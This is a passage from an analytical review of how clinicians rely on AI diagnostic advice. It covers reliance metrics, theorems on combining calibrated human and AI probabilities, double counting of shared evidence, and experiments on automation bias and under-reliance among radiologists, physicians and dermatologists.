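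Reliance measures also depend on how common the disease is among the cases. A clinician might accept 90% of an AI's advice that a disease is present but 50% of its advice that it is absent, perhaps because missing the disease seems worse. If the disease is present in three-quarters of the cases in which only the AI is right, the clinician's RAIR is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%. If it is present in one-tenth of them, the RAIR is 54%, even though the clinician responds to the advice in the same way. Experiments often include a higher proportion of sick patients or harder cases than clinicians normally see, and the knee MRI study used scans that a radiologist had selected as challenging, so a RAIR from an experiment may not hold in a clinic.

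The mix of diseases in an AI's training data can also change people's behaviour. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* tested this with 46 people recruited online, who decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each participant worked with one model trained on balanced data and another trained on data with too many dengue cases. With the balanced model, participants got better over time at matching their reliance to the quality of the advice, but the unbalanced data disrupted this ability. Participants tended to neglect how common each disease is, and this tendency and the model's bias towards dengue reinforced each other. The participants were lay people judging three illnesses from lists of symptoms. Physicians know that dengue is rare in most places and might resist the bias better. Still, the same people relied more or less appropriately depending on the model's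 errors, which shows that reliance is not a fixed trait of the user.

The most serious omission for safety is the severity of errors. The first radiologist gave up 40 right answers, which gives an RSR of 60% whether those patients were healthy or had pneumonia. With the earlier weights of twenty to one, the harm is 40 units if all 40 were healthy and treated needlessly, but 800 if all 40 had pneumonia that the radiologist missed.

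Pursuing a higher RAIR can make patients less safe. Suppose a radiologist first suspects pneumonia in 100 patients, the AI finds no pneumonia in any of them, and ten of them have it.

| Radiologist's choice | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy | Units of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 0% | 90% | 200 |
| Always keeps the first answer | 0% | 100% | 10% | 90 |

If nothing distinguishes the ten patients from the other 90, treating all 100 does less than half the harm of following the advice, although it means rejecting right advice 90 times. Guo and colleagues' framework can account for this, because its ideal decision-maker would also treat all 100 patients if decisions were scored by these harms. But the framework doesn't specify who decides how much each harm counts, and a benchmark based on accuracy alone has the same defect as RAIR.

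### Whether reliance is the right target

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Over-Relying on Reliance*. They argue that research on clinical decision support has become trapped by its focus on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task (TRAP). All four rest on the assumption that a clinician accepts or rejects an output that directly answers the clinical question, but real use is often different. A physician may take one part of a treatment recommendation and leave the rest. Software that gets attention in an experiment may be useless on a ward if its advice appears only after the physician has placed the order. Clinicians may also value a tool for something other than the decision, such as an explanation that helps them justify a plan to a colleague.

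Sivaraman and colleagues' most challenging point concerns wrong advice. Experiments count a clinician who follows a wrong diagnosis as misled, but in practice the diagnosis might prompt a test or an early follow-up appointment that helps the patient. This is possible, but a wrong suggestion can also lead to an invasive test or delay the right treatment. Sivaraman and colleagues are right that measuring reliance does not show which of these happens. To find out, researchers have to follow what clinicians do next and what happens to the patients.

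The strength of the objection depends on the kind of decision support. When a language model gives a physician a ranked list of diagnoses and a plan, she might adopt the second diagnosis, reject the recommended drug and order a test that isn't in the output, and none of the eight patterns describes that response. The patterns fit reasonably well when an AI gives a second opinion on whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, because the radiologist essentially either accepts or rejects it.

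Cabitza and colleagues have second opinions of this sort in mind when they propose their score as a recognised criterion for approving and certifying such systems. They accept that researchers must first validate it in live clinical settings. They could also reply that a regulator has to judge a product before it reaches patients, when controlled tests on cases with known answers are among the few sources of evidence available. Sivaraman and colleagues themselves ask for more realistic experiments and do not want to abandon reliance measures entirely. A bad result in a controlled test can be informative even if a good one proves little. For example, if radiologists give up 40% of their right answers in a quiet experiment, the manufacturer should have to explain why they would do better on a busy night.

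That reply justifies measuring reliance before approval, but not setting a pass mark on the AR score. A product could fail even if its users resolved every disagreement correctly, if they did not also become more confident, and a product could pass if its users grew more confident while missing serious disease. A regulator would learn more from the number of cases in each of the eight patterns, reported separately for patients with and without the disease. Anyone could use those counts to see the shared errors and to calculate RAIR, RSR and the harm, weighting each kind of error as they think right.

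## Whether calibrated probabilities show which advice to follow

The first premise of the argument for calibrated reliance is that what clinicians see is enough to tell them which advice to follow. Many systems show a probability beside their advice, and if it is calibrated, the clinician knows how often advice with a given score is right. She also has some degree of confidence in her own opinion. Two theorems show that following whichever opinion has the higher probability can fail even when both sets of probabilities are perfectly calibrated. This is because calibration describes the system and the clinician separately, and she has to choose between them.

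### Two calibrated opinions on 700 patients

Suppose a doctor and an AI each estimate the probability that a patient has a certain disease. The 700 patients fall into three groups.

| Group | Patients | Sick | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 60 | 60% | 10% |
| Y | 100 | 60 | 10% | 60% |
| Z | 500 | 0 | 10% | 10% |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. The doctor estimates a 60% chance of being sick for each of the 100 patients in group X, and 60 of them are sick. She estimates 10% for each of the 600 patients in groups Y and Z, and 60 of them, or 10%, are sick. The same holds for the AI, except that it estimates 60% for group Y and 10% for groups X and Z.

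If an estimate above 50% counts as a diagnosis, the doctor working alone diagnoses everyone in group X. She is right about 60 patients there, 40 in group Y and all 500 in group Z, so she classifies 600 correctly and finds 60 of the 120 sick patients. The AI working alone does equally well.

Now the doctor sees the AI's estimates and follows the more confident one, the AI's or their own, meaning whichever is further from 50%. The two disagree about the 200 patients in X and Y, where one estimate is 10% and the other is 60%. The 10% estimate is further from 50%, so the doctor always concludes that the patient is healthy. Averaging the two estimates gives 35%, which leads to the same decision.

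| Method | Classified correctly | Sick patients found |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone, or AI alone | 600 | 60 |
| Follow the more confident | 580 | 0 |
| Average the two estimates | 580 | 0 |
| Know how the estimates combine | 620 | 120 |

Both sensible methods do worse than either party alone and miss every sick patient. Someone who knew that a disagreement here means a 60% chance of disease would diagnose the disease in all 200 disputed patients. They would find all 120 sick patients but also raise 80 false alarms.

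### No fixed rule is always safe

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved that the problem goes beyond these two methods. They define a collaboration strategy as a fixed rule that takes each party's probability and returns yes or no. A strategy is *reliable* if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate party in every population where all parties are calibrated. It is *non-collaborative* if it always gives the same party's answer, apart from ties at exactly 50% and cases where another party is completely certain. They proved that every reliable strategy is non-collaborative. Any other rule for combining two parties' probabilities will therefore be less accurate than both parties in some population where both are calibrated.

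One simple rule is to diagnose every patient whose probability of disease either party puts above 50%. This rule gets the best possible result for the 700 patients in the first hospital, but it may not do so in a second hospital with another 700 patients.

| Patients | Sick | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 60% | 10% |
| 100 | 0 | 10% | 60% |
| 150 | 150 | 60% | 60% |
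| 350 | 45 | 10% | 10% |

Both parties are again calibrated, because 150 of the 250 patients each rates at 60% are sick, as are 45 of the 450 each rates at 10%. Each alone classifies 555 patients correctly. Diagnosing everyone whom either party rates at 60% classifies 455 correctly, because the 200 patients they disagree about are all healthy. Following the more confident party failed in the first hospital, but here it classifies 655 correctly.

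When the doctor and the AI disagree about a patient, the doctor sees the same two numbers in both hospitals. A fixed rule can treat the two kinds of disagreement in only four ways. It can diagnose the patient in both cases, which fails in the second hospital, or in neither, which fails in the first. It can also always side with the doctor or always side with the AI, but neither is collaboration. The general proof has the same structure. For each party, Peng and colleagues take a set of estimates on which the rule departs from that party's answer and construct a population in which departing is a mistake. They then mix these populations so that the rule does worse than every party.

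This happens because one party's estimates can be calibrated overall but wrong on average for patients given a particular estimate by the other party. In the first hospital, the AI's 10% is correct on average for the 600 patients who receive it, but the true figure is 60% among the 100 of them whom the doctor puts at 60%. In the second hospital, the true figure for patients with the same two estimates is zero. The AI's own record of predictions and outcomes would not reveal this, however long it was.

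Calibrated probabilities show which advice to follow only when they are exactly 0% or 100%. If a calibrated AI gives a probability of exactly 0%, no patient with that score has the disease, whatever the doctor believes. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest one safe form of collaboration, in which one party makes the decisions and the other overrides only errors that it is certain about. Even a probability of 99% is not enough, because it could be badly wrong for the patients on whom the doctor disagrees. Few medical predictions are completely certain, so these overrides would mostly correct obvious mistakes, such as a report on the wrong patient's X-ray.

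The theorem limits what a physician can infer from the two probabilities alone, but she doesn't have to follow a fixed rule. She can examine the patient again, ask why the score is low, or recall how earlier disagreements turned out. The first premise holds only if she also knows why she and the software disagree, or what usually happens when they disagree in that way.

### When a higher score should count for less

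If a reasonable physician treats a patient at a certain level of her own worry and a certain AI score, most people would expect her to also treat a patient for whom both are higher. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, call such a policy monotone. They prove that in infinitely many situations every monotone policy is worse than the best policy, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the physician's worry rises with the true risk.

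The invented figures below illustrate how this happens with the sepsis score. The physician is either worried about a patient or not, and the score is either 20% or 40%.

| Physician | Score | Patients | With sepsis | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 20% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Worried | 40% | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Not worried | 20% | 300 | 20 | 7% |
| Not worried | 40% | 100 | 40 | 40% |

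The score is calibrated, since 80 of the 400 patients scored at 20% have sepsis, as do 80 of the 200 scored at 40%. The physician's worry is also informative. Half of the patients who worry her have sepsis, compared with 15% of the others. Yet among the patients who worry her, those with the lower score are at higher risk. This could be because a fast pulse raises both the score and her worry, so when both are high they often reflect the same sign. When she worries despite a low score, she may have noticed something the software cannot detect, such as mottled skin in a patient whose heart medication keeps the pulse slow.

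The policy that classifies the most patients correctly is to treat only the worrying patients with the lower score. It gets 460 of the 600 right, while no monotone policy gets more than 440. To find the better policy, the physician would have to treat a patient at 20% and withhold treatment from an equally worrying patient at 40%, which would look absurd to her and to anyone who reviewed her decisions.

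Improving the software's calibration would not help, because it is already perfect. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the problem can remain even if the software outputs the true probability of disease given all the data it receives. The physician's confidence also depends on things that are not in those data, and the software's probability averages over them.

### Matching the software's confidence to the clinician's

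They propose a property called human-alignment. The AI's confidence is aligned with the clinician's if the true risk never falls when both rise. Under perfect alignment, some monotone policy is optimal, so a physician who trusts higher scores more is using the right kind of policy, though not necessarily the best one.

Real systems can only be approximately aligned. If α is the permitted alignment error, the best monotone policy loses at most α × [*B* + 1.5 × *C*] per patient compared with the best policy of any kind. Here *B* is the benefit of treating a sick patient rather than missing the disease, and *C* is the benefit of sparing a healthy patient a needless treatment. With the weights used earlier, *B* is 20 and *C* is 1, so the sum in brackets is 21.5 units of harm. An alignment error of one percentage point therefore guarantees only that the loss is at most 215 units per 1,000 patients,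 compared with the 290 units of total harm the original sepsis flag caused. The actual loss may be far smaller, but when a missed case is so much worse than a false alarm, the guarantee is weak unless alignment is almost perfect.

Software can achieve alignment through multicalibration, which means calibration within each of several groups as well as overall. Here the groups are the physician's levels of confidence. The physician first records whether she is worried, and the software then corrects its score using past patients about whom she was equally worried. In the sepsis example, a score of 20% becomes 60% for patients who worry her and 7% for those who do not, while the 40% scores stay the same. She can then treat everyone with a score above 50% and make 460 correct decisions.

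The corrected score already includes the clinician's opinion, so in this example she could follow it every time. Her judgement is now an input to the software rather than a check on it. The method also requires a record of how confident she was before seeing the advice, and enough past patients with known outcomes at every level of confidence, so using more levels requires more patients.

The evidence that alignment helps comes from lay people doing simple tasks. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first re-analysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people who dated paintings, detected sarcasm, recognised American cities or guessed incomes with an AI's help. People with advice outperformed the AI alone only at recognising cities, where alignment was almost perfect. This is weak evidence that alignment made the difference, because the four tasks differ in many other ways.

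*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) gave a better test, using a card game with 703 people. Each person saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw a perfectly calibrated AI's probability and could change their guess. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw. When people's first guess was poor, those in the better-aligned groups ended with the best available guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group. The advice was equally well calibrated in all three groups, so calibration alone did not determine how useful it was.

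Repairing poor alignment was much less effective. Multicalibration, using data from 302 of the participants, reduced the largest alignment error in the worst group from 0.20 to 0.12, but people then made the best guess only about two percentage points more often. Finer groups or more data might increase this gain. So far, the experiment gives stronger evidence that poor alignment harms decisions than that multicalibration improves them.

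Alignment may also make it easier to learn from experience. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, measured learning by regret, the total benefit that a decision-maker loses while working out the best policy. Without alignment, she may have to learn separately what to do for every combination of her confidence and the AI's. In the worst case, regret over *T* decisions grows at least in proportion to √(*H* × *B* × *T*), where *H* and *B* are the numbers of confidence levels that she and the AI use. With perfect alignment, she only has to learn one cut-off for the AI's score at each level of her own confidence. Regret then grows no faster than √(*H* × *T* × log *T*), however finely the AI's scores are divided.

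In tests on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks, algorithms that assumed alignment learned faster than one that did not, even though alignment was imperfect. The exception was the income-guessing task. The proofs assume that the decision-maker eventually learns the truth about every case, whatever she decided. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give the example of a doctor who starts an antibiotic and later receives the culture result. The assumption often fails for patients a doctor sends home without a test, so a wrong policy towards them can go uncorrected.

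### Counting the same evidence twice

Both theorems depend on how the clinician's evidence overlaps with the software's. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured how radiologists deal with that overlap. The study first circulated in 2023 and used an AI from 2019. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients, with or without the AI's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI had only the image. Some radiologists assessed the same patients both with and without the AI, most of them at least two weeks apart. Five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference diagnoses, so "accuracy" here means agreement with expert opinion, not with a definitive test.

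The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not improve their accuracy on average, because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Accuracy rose when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and fell when its probability was in the uncertain middle range. It also rose for radiologists who had been unsure and fell for those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. The clinical history improved accuracy by about 4%, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

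Extra information cannot make an ideal decision-maker worse on average, so the radiologists must have been using it wrongly. Agarwal and colleagues describe how they combined it with this equation:

log odds after the advice = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log odds before the advice

An ideal decision-maker has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only what the AI's evidence adds to her own. The best-fitting model had *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, and treated the AI's evidence as independent of the radiologist's. The radiologists therefore gave the AI too little weight and ignored the fact that they and the AI had looked at the same image.

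A hypothetical case shows how the errors interact. Suppose a condition is present in 10% of X-rays. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and estimates 30%, and the AI also gives 30% because of the same shadow. If the AI has detected nothing else, the right answer is still 30%. The AI's evidence raised the odds from the base rate by a factor of 3.86. If the radiologist treated the two opinions as independent and gave both full weight, she would multiply her own odds of 0.43 by 3.86 and arrive at 62%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she would arrive at about 40%.

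Giving the AI too little weight partly offsets her error of counting the shadow twice. Training that only persuaded her to trust the AI more would move her estimate from 40% towards 62%, further from the truth. Agarwal and colleagues prove that underweighting advice never makes it harmful on its own, but ignoring that the clinician and the AI share evidence can. So a hospital that found its radiologists under-trusting an accurate AI might do harm by correcting only that. In Guo and colleagues' terms, much of the problem is discrimination loss.

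The usual measure of diagnostic accuracy, the area under the ROC curve, runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. In the experiment, the AI scored 0.85, and a statistical model that optimally combined its probabilities with the radiologists' scored 0.88, so the two opinions together contained slightly more information than the AI's alone. The radiologists failed to use the extra information, partly because the screen didn't show how much the AI's evidence overlapped with their own.

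The same double counting appears when a formula combines the two judgments. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested a standard formula that assumes the human's and the model's errors are independent once the true answer is known. They used it to combine an image classifier's predictions with real people's answers, and varied how well calibrated the classifier was. The best-calibrated version never produced the best combination. In a test on skin lesions with simulated humans, the best-calibrated classifier did produce the best combination when the simulated human saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. When the simulated human saw the same image as the classifier, the worst-calibrated classifier produced the most accurate combination.

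Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, built a general theory on the radiologists' error. In their model, advice helps when the value of what it adds exceeds the loss from double counting. With little overlap between the human's and the AI's evidence, even a weak AI helps. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes decisions worse and only a stronger one improves them. With high overlap, having the AI advise the human is never the best arrangement, and one of them should decide alone. These results come from a model of behaviour, but they explain why equally accurate AIs can improve decisions in one specialty and worsen them in another.

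Later evidence makes it less certain that the equation Agarwal and colleagues used describes the behaviour accurately. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, collected 60,252 pairs of estimates from 377 Americans, who judged whether people in photographs were over 21 before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. Participants changed their estimates most when they had been almost sure and the AI contradicted them. That kind of equation predicts the reverse, and two other models fitted the data better. But the participants were not experts, and the AI gave only the more likely answer, without a probability. The finding that radiologists gained nothing on average comes directly from comparing their answers with and without the AI, so it does not depend on the equation.

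### Guarantees and typical results

The theorems show that bad combinations are possible, not that they are common. Peng and colleagues allow any population, including ones as contrived as the two hospitals. They also count every error equally and consider only yes-or-no answers. Whether the result holds for other ways of scoring decisions is partly an open question. It fails when the score is the squared distance between the estimate and the truth, because the average of two estimates is then never worse than the worse of the two. In the first hospital, averaging reduces the squared error from 0.111 to 0.094, although the decisions based on the averaged estimates miss every sick patient.

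The 50% cut-off also matters, because a lower one would replace missed cases with overtreatment. If a missed case did twenty times the harm of a needless treatment, a doctor should treat anyone whose risk exceeded 1 in 21, or about 5%. Both the doctor and the AI would then treat all 700 patients in the first hospital, and averaging their estimates would change nothing. No sick patient would go untreated, but 580 healthy people would receive treatment, compared with 80 if the doctor knew the joint pattern.

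The broadest evidence on typical results is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment allowed a comparison of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) gives the meta-analysis's main result as a Hedges' g of −0.23, meaning the combinations did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the human and the AI. The combinations beat both in only 30% of cases.

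This fits the theorems but does not confirm them, because people in experiments also misread, tire and hold on to their first answers. The studies cover many tasks besides medicine and predate today's models. MIT Sloan, where the researchers work, reports that combinations of people and AI did best in creating content and in tasks where people alone outperformed the AI. Tasks of the second kind will become rarer as models overtake clinicians at more diagnostic tasks. The case for a combined decision will then depend more on information that clinicians have and the software lacks.

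Later theory identifies correlated errors as the main obstacle. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* proves that above a critical correlation, no way of combining the two parties' answers can be more accurate than the better of the two alone. In the invented example of the radiologist who read 1,000 X-rays, she and the AI shared 50 errors, so always choosing correctly between their answers would have given 95% accuracy. If all 150 of the AI's errors had been among her 200, the maximum would have been 85%, the AI's own accuracy. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested current models on real forecasting questions and found that their errors did not naturally have the structure needed for gains. Prompts designed to make the models err differently from people had little effect.

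Diagnosis may offer better prospects. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed clinicians and AI models were more accurate than clinicians or models alone, because the two made different kinds of mistakes. This is compatible with the theorems, which rule out a guarantee for every population, since a rule can still work well in the populations that hospitals actually have. However, the study pooled the diagnoses of several people and models, which is a different task from one physician deciding whether to defer to one program.

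### Learning from past disagreements

A hospital can find out which kind of population it has by recording what happens when its clinicians and software disagree. In the first hospital, 60% of disputed patients were sick, and in the second none were. Following up ten disputed patients would almost certainly distinguish the two, because the chance of finding no disease among ten such patients in the first hospital is about one in ten thousand. Realistic differences are smaller, so they take longer to establish. To show reliably that the clinician is right in 60% of a certain kind of disagreement, rather than 50%, a hospital would need to follow up about 200 of them.

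Data of this kind can restore the gains that calibration alone cannot guarantee. Peng and colleagues point to methods that learn from human predictions, AI predictions and outcomes recorded together. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies the idea to lists of possible answers. A human proposes a list, and the AI removes or adds options according to two thresholds learned from data. Across several domains, the resulting lists outperformed those made by the human or the AI alone.

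The direction of a disagreement between a clinician and an AI can indicate how likely the clinician is to be right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined how radiologists used an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, in routine care. Follow-up imaging was more likely to confirm the radiologists' reading when they diagnosed a clot the AI had not flagged than when they dismissed one it had flagged. A department with such a record could tell its radiologists which of their overrides to double-check, information that no confidence score gives them.

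The record is hard to collect because it requires the same first opinions and confirmed diagnoses as RAIR and RSR. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study also differed widely in skill, so a pattern that holds for a whole department may not hold for its best or worst member. The record also leaves out some of what clinicians know. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a system assigning each case to the human or the model will generally make avoidable errors if the human relies on information the system cannot observe. A physician who notices mottled skin may be right to override a low score, but unless she records what she saw, the software cannot learn when to defer to her.

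## What clinicians do when the advice is wrong

The second premise of the argument is that clinicians use the information they have to follow good advice and reject bad advice. Researchers test this by giving clinicians a case with deliberately wrong advice and counting how often they accept it. If the case contains enough information to expose the error, accepting the advice counts against the second premise, not the first.

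### Accepting wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

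| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so experience made a clear difference only when the suggestion was wrong. Even then, it gave limited protection. The senior group, which averaged more than 15 years of experience according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), still got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

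These percentages are not RSR, because the radiologists did not record an answer before they saw the suggestion. The inexperienced group kept about a quarter of their right answers if they would have rated 80% of the 12 mammograms correctly on their own, or about half if the mammograms were hard and they would have rated only 40% correctly.

Two smaller studies avoid this problem because the same people also read the images without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 63% of readings without the AI but in 23% with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each percentage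 is based on only 30 readings.

The other study, which Sánchez describes, examined errors of omission. Ten breast-screening readers from England's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts, while researchers tracked their eye movements. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The readers had the same images both times, but many missed cancers with the AI that they found without it.

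*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* examines whether training in the weaknesses of AI helps physicians when its advice is wrong. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of such training, including how to evaluate a language model's output critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult their usual resources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. Half the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Using the model was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician.

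Three physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), answers earn points for plausible diagnoses, findings that support or oppose them, the leading diagnosis and sensible next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Advice with planted errors | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
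|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The differences are averages over all six cases. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about twice as large, or 28 points of reasoning score.

However, physicians believing the errors may not explain all of that loss. The comparison group had sound advice on the same three cases, so a physician who spotted every planted error and ignored the advice might still have scored lower for lack of that help. A third group working without the model would have separated the two effects. Sánchez points out that there was no untrained group either, so the trial cannot show that training was useless. It does show that the model's errors still affected trained physicians who were free to ignore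 it. A later trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, found that warning cues improved scores.

### Outcomes that contradict the software

Clinicians who don't spot an error immediately might still learn from what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments, with 105 and 118 people who described themselves as physicians on an online research platform. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The participant decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

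The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug did nothing. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues treated the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating, which is 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

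| | Label | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, participants treated the "high sensitivity" patients more often and thought the drug worked better for them. When the drug was effective, this harmed the patients labelled as less sensitive. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others, simply because fewer of the others received the drug.

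That gap also makes the labels look right. A physician who only counted recoveries would see more of them among the patients the AI had labeled "high sensitivity". She would have to compare treated with untreated patients within each group to discover the error. The average participant left only about three "high sensitivity" patients untreated, too few for a useful comparison.

This cannot explain the second experiment, where about 21 of 30 patients in each group would recover whatever the participant did. In that experiment, participants who gave the useless drug more often tended to rate it as more effective. In both experiments, the ratings for "high sensitivity" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. This would be expected if participants judged the drug mainly by the patients they had treated.

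Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been sensible at first, because the participants knew nothing about the disease and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. This justifies the early treatment decisions better than the final ratings, which participants gave after seeing 60 outcomes. The setting was also artificial, since a real physician would know the patient's history and usually have more options than to treat or not. Because every participant saw the labels, the experiments do not show how well physicians would have judged the drug without them.

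Even so, the participants had faster and more complete feedback than most hospitals provide. These results suggest that clinicians won't reliably remember their past disagreements with software, so someone has to tabulate the outcomes for them.

### Doubting advice and accepting it anyway

In the first of these experiments, participants' attitudes towards AI did not predict how often they gave the treatment, and neither did how reliable they thought this AI was. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) examined the gap between trust and reliance more directly. They recruited 59 registered nurses and nine physicians from an online panel. Each participant read 21 short cases with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. The researchers had deliberately made the AI's advice wrong in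 11 of them. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it, then learned whether it was correct.

Participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, before they received any feedback on the case. Yet they accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). They also failed to accept 16% of the correct ones (112 of 680), or 13% excluding the 26 cases in which time ran out.

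The participants showed some discernment, making the right choice in 66% of cases, compared with the 52% they would have got right by rejecting all the advice. But their judgment was a poor safeguard, because they accepted 50% of the wrong advice even though they earned points for rejecting it and had learned from the feedback that the AI was often wrong.

The trust ratings help explain how this could happen. In Choudhury and colleagues' statistical model, average trust for a nurse with up to ten years of experience and one of the easier cases is about 4.8 for a correct recommendation and 4.0, the middle of the scale, for a wrong one. A clinician can only accept or reject the advice, so a drop in trust changes her decision only if her trust falls below the level she needs to accept it. For many participants, a drop to the middle of the scale may not have been enough to make them reject the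 advice.

In one of the two series of cases, average trust was 5.4 after four correct recommendations and fell to 3.6 when the first planted error appeared. Even so, 16 of the 34 participants accepted the wrong recommendation.

These are group averages, so they don't prove that the same person both doubted a recommendation and accepted it. The 16 who accepted may have been the ones who still trusted it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) gives clearer evidence of a gap between one person's judgement and actions. In this simulation, residents (doctors in specialist training) read breast images with an AI's estimate of risk. When the estimate was wrong but the resident had chosen the correct BI-RADS category, the resident still changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases.

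Choudhury and colleagues call their study a pilot, and its cases limit what it shows about practice. A language model drafted the cases from a 2010 textbook, and a single physician reviewed them. The task also required some diagnoses that nurses do not usually make. Participants did not give their own answers before seeing the advice, so nobody can tell how many would have made the same mistakes without it.

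### Rejecting good advice along with bad

Dermatologists behaved very differently in an experiment reported in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025). This was a separate study from the treatment experiments, although it also had 223 participants. All were specialists, with 15 years of experience on average, and they classified images of skin lesions with advice from an AI. Their RSR was 85.6%, so they usually kept a right answer when the AI was wrong. Their RAIR was only 10%, so they rarely adopted the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong. Earlier simulations with radiologists, endoscopists and other professionals also found more under-reliance than over-reliance.

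The dermatologists usually resisted wrong advice, but their RSR of 85.6% is weak support for the second premise because a clinician who ignores all advice has an RSR of 100%. The counts suggest that they were closer to ignoring all advice than to judging each piece of it well.

| | Cases | Dermatologist's final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, dermatologist first wrong | 1,384 | 139 |
| AI wrong, dermatologist first right | 569 | 487 |
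| Total | 1,953 | 626 |

The two rates add up to about 96%. A clinician who cannot tell good advice from bad would score 100%, so by this measure the dermatologists showed no discernment. Küper and colleagues report that participants relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice, but the difference was only a tenth of a standard deviation. With the advice, participants changed 139 answers from wrong to right and 82 from right to wrong, and overall accuracy rose by just one percentage point.

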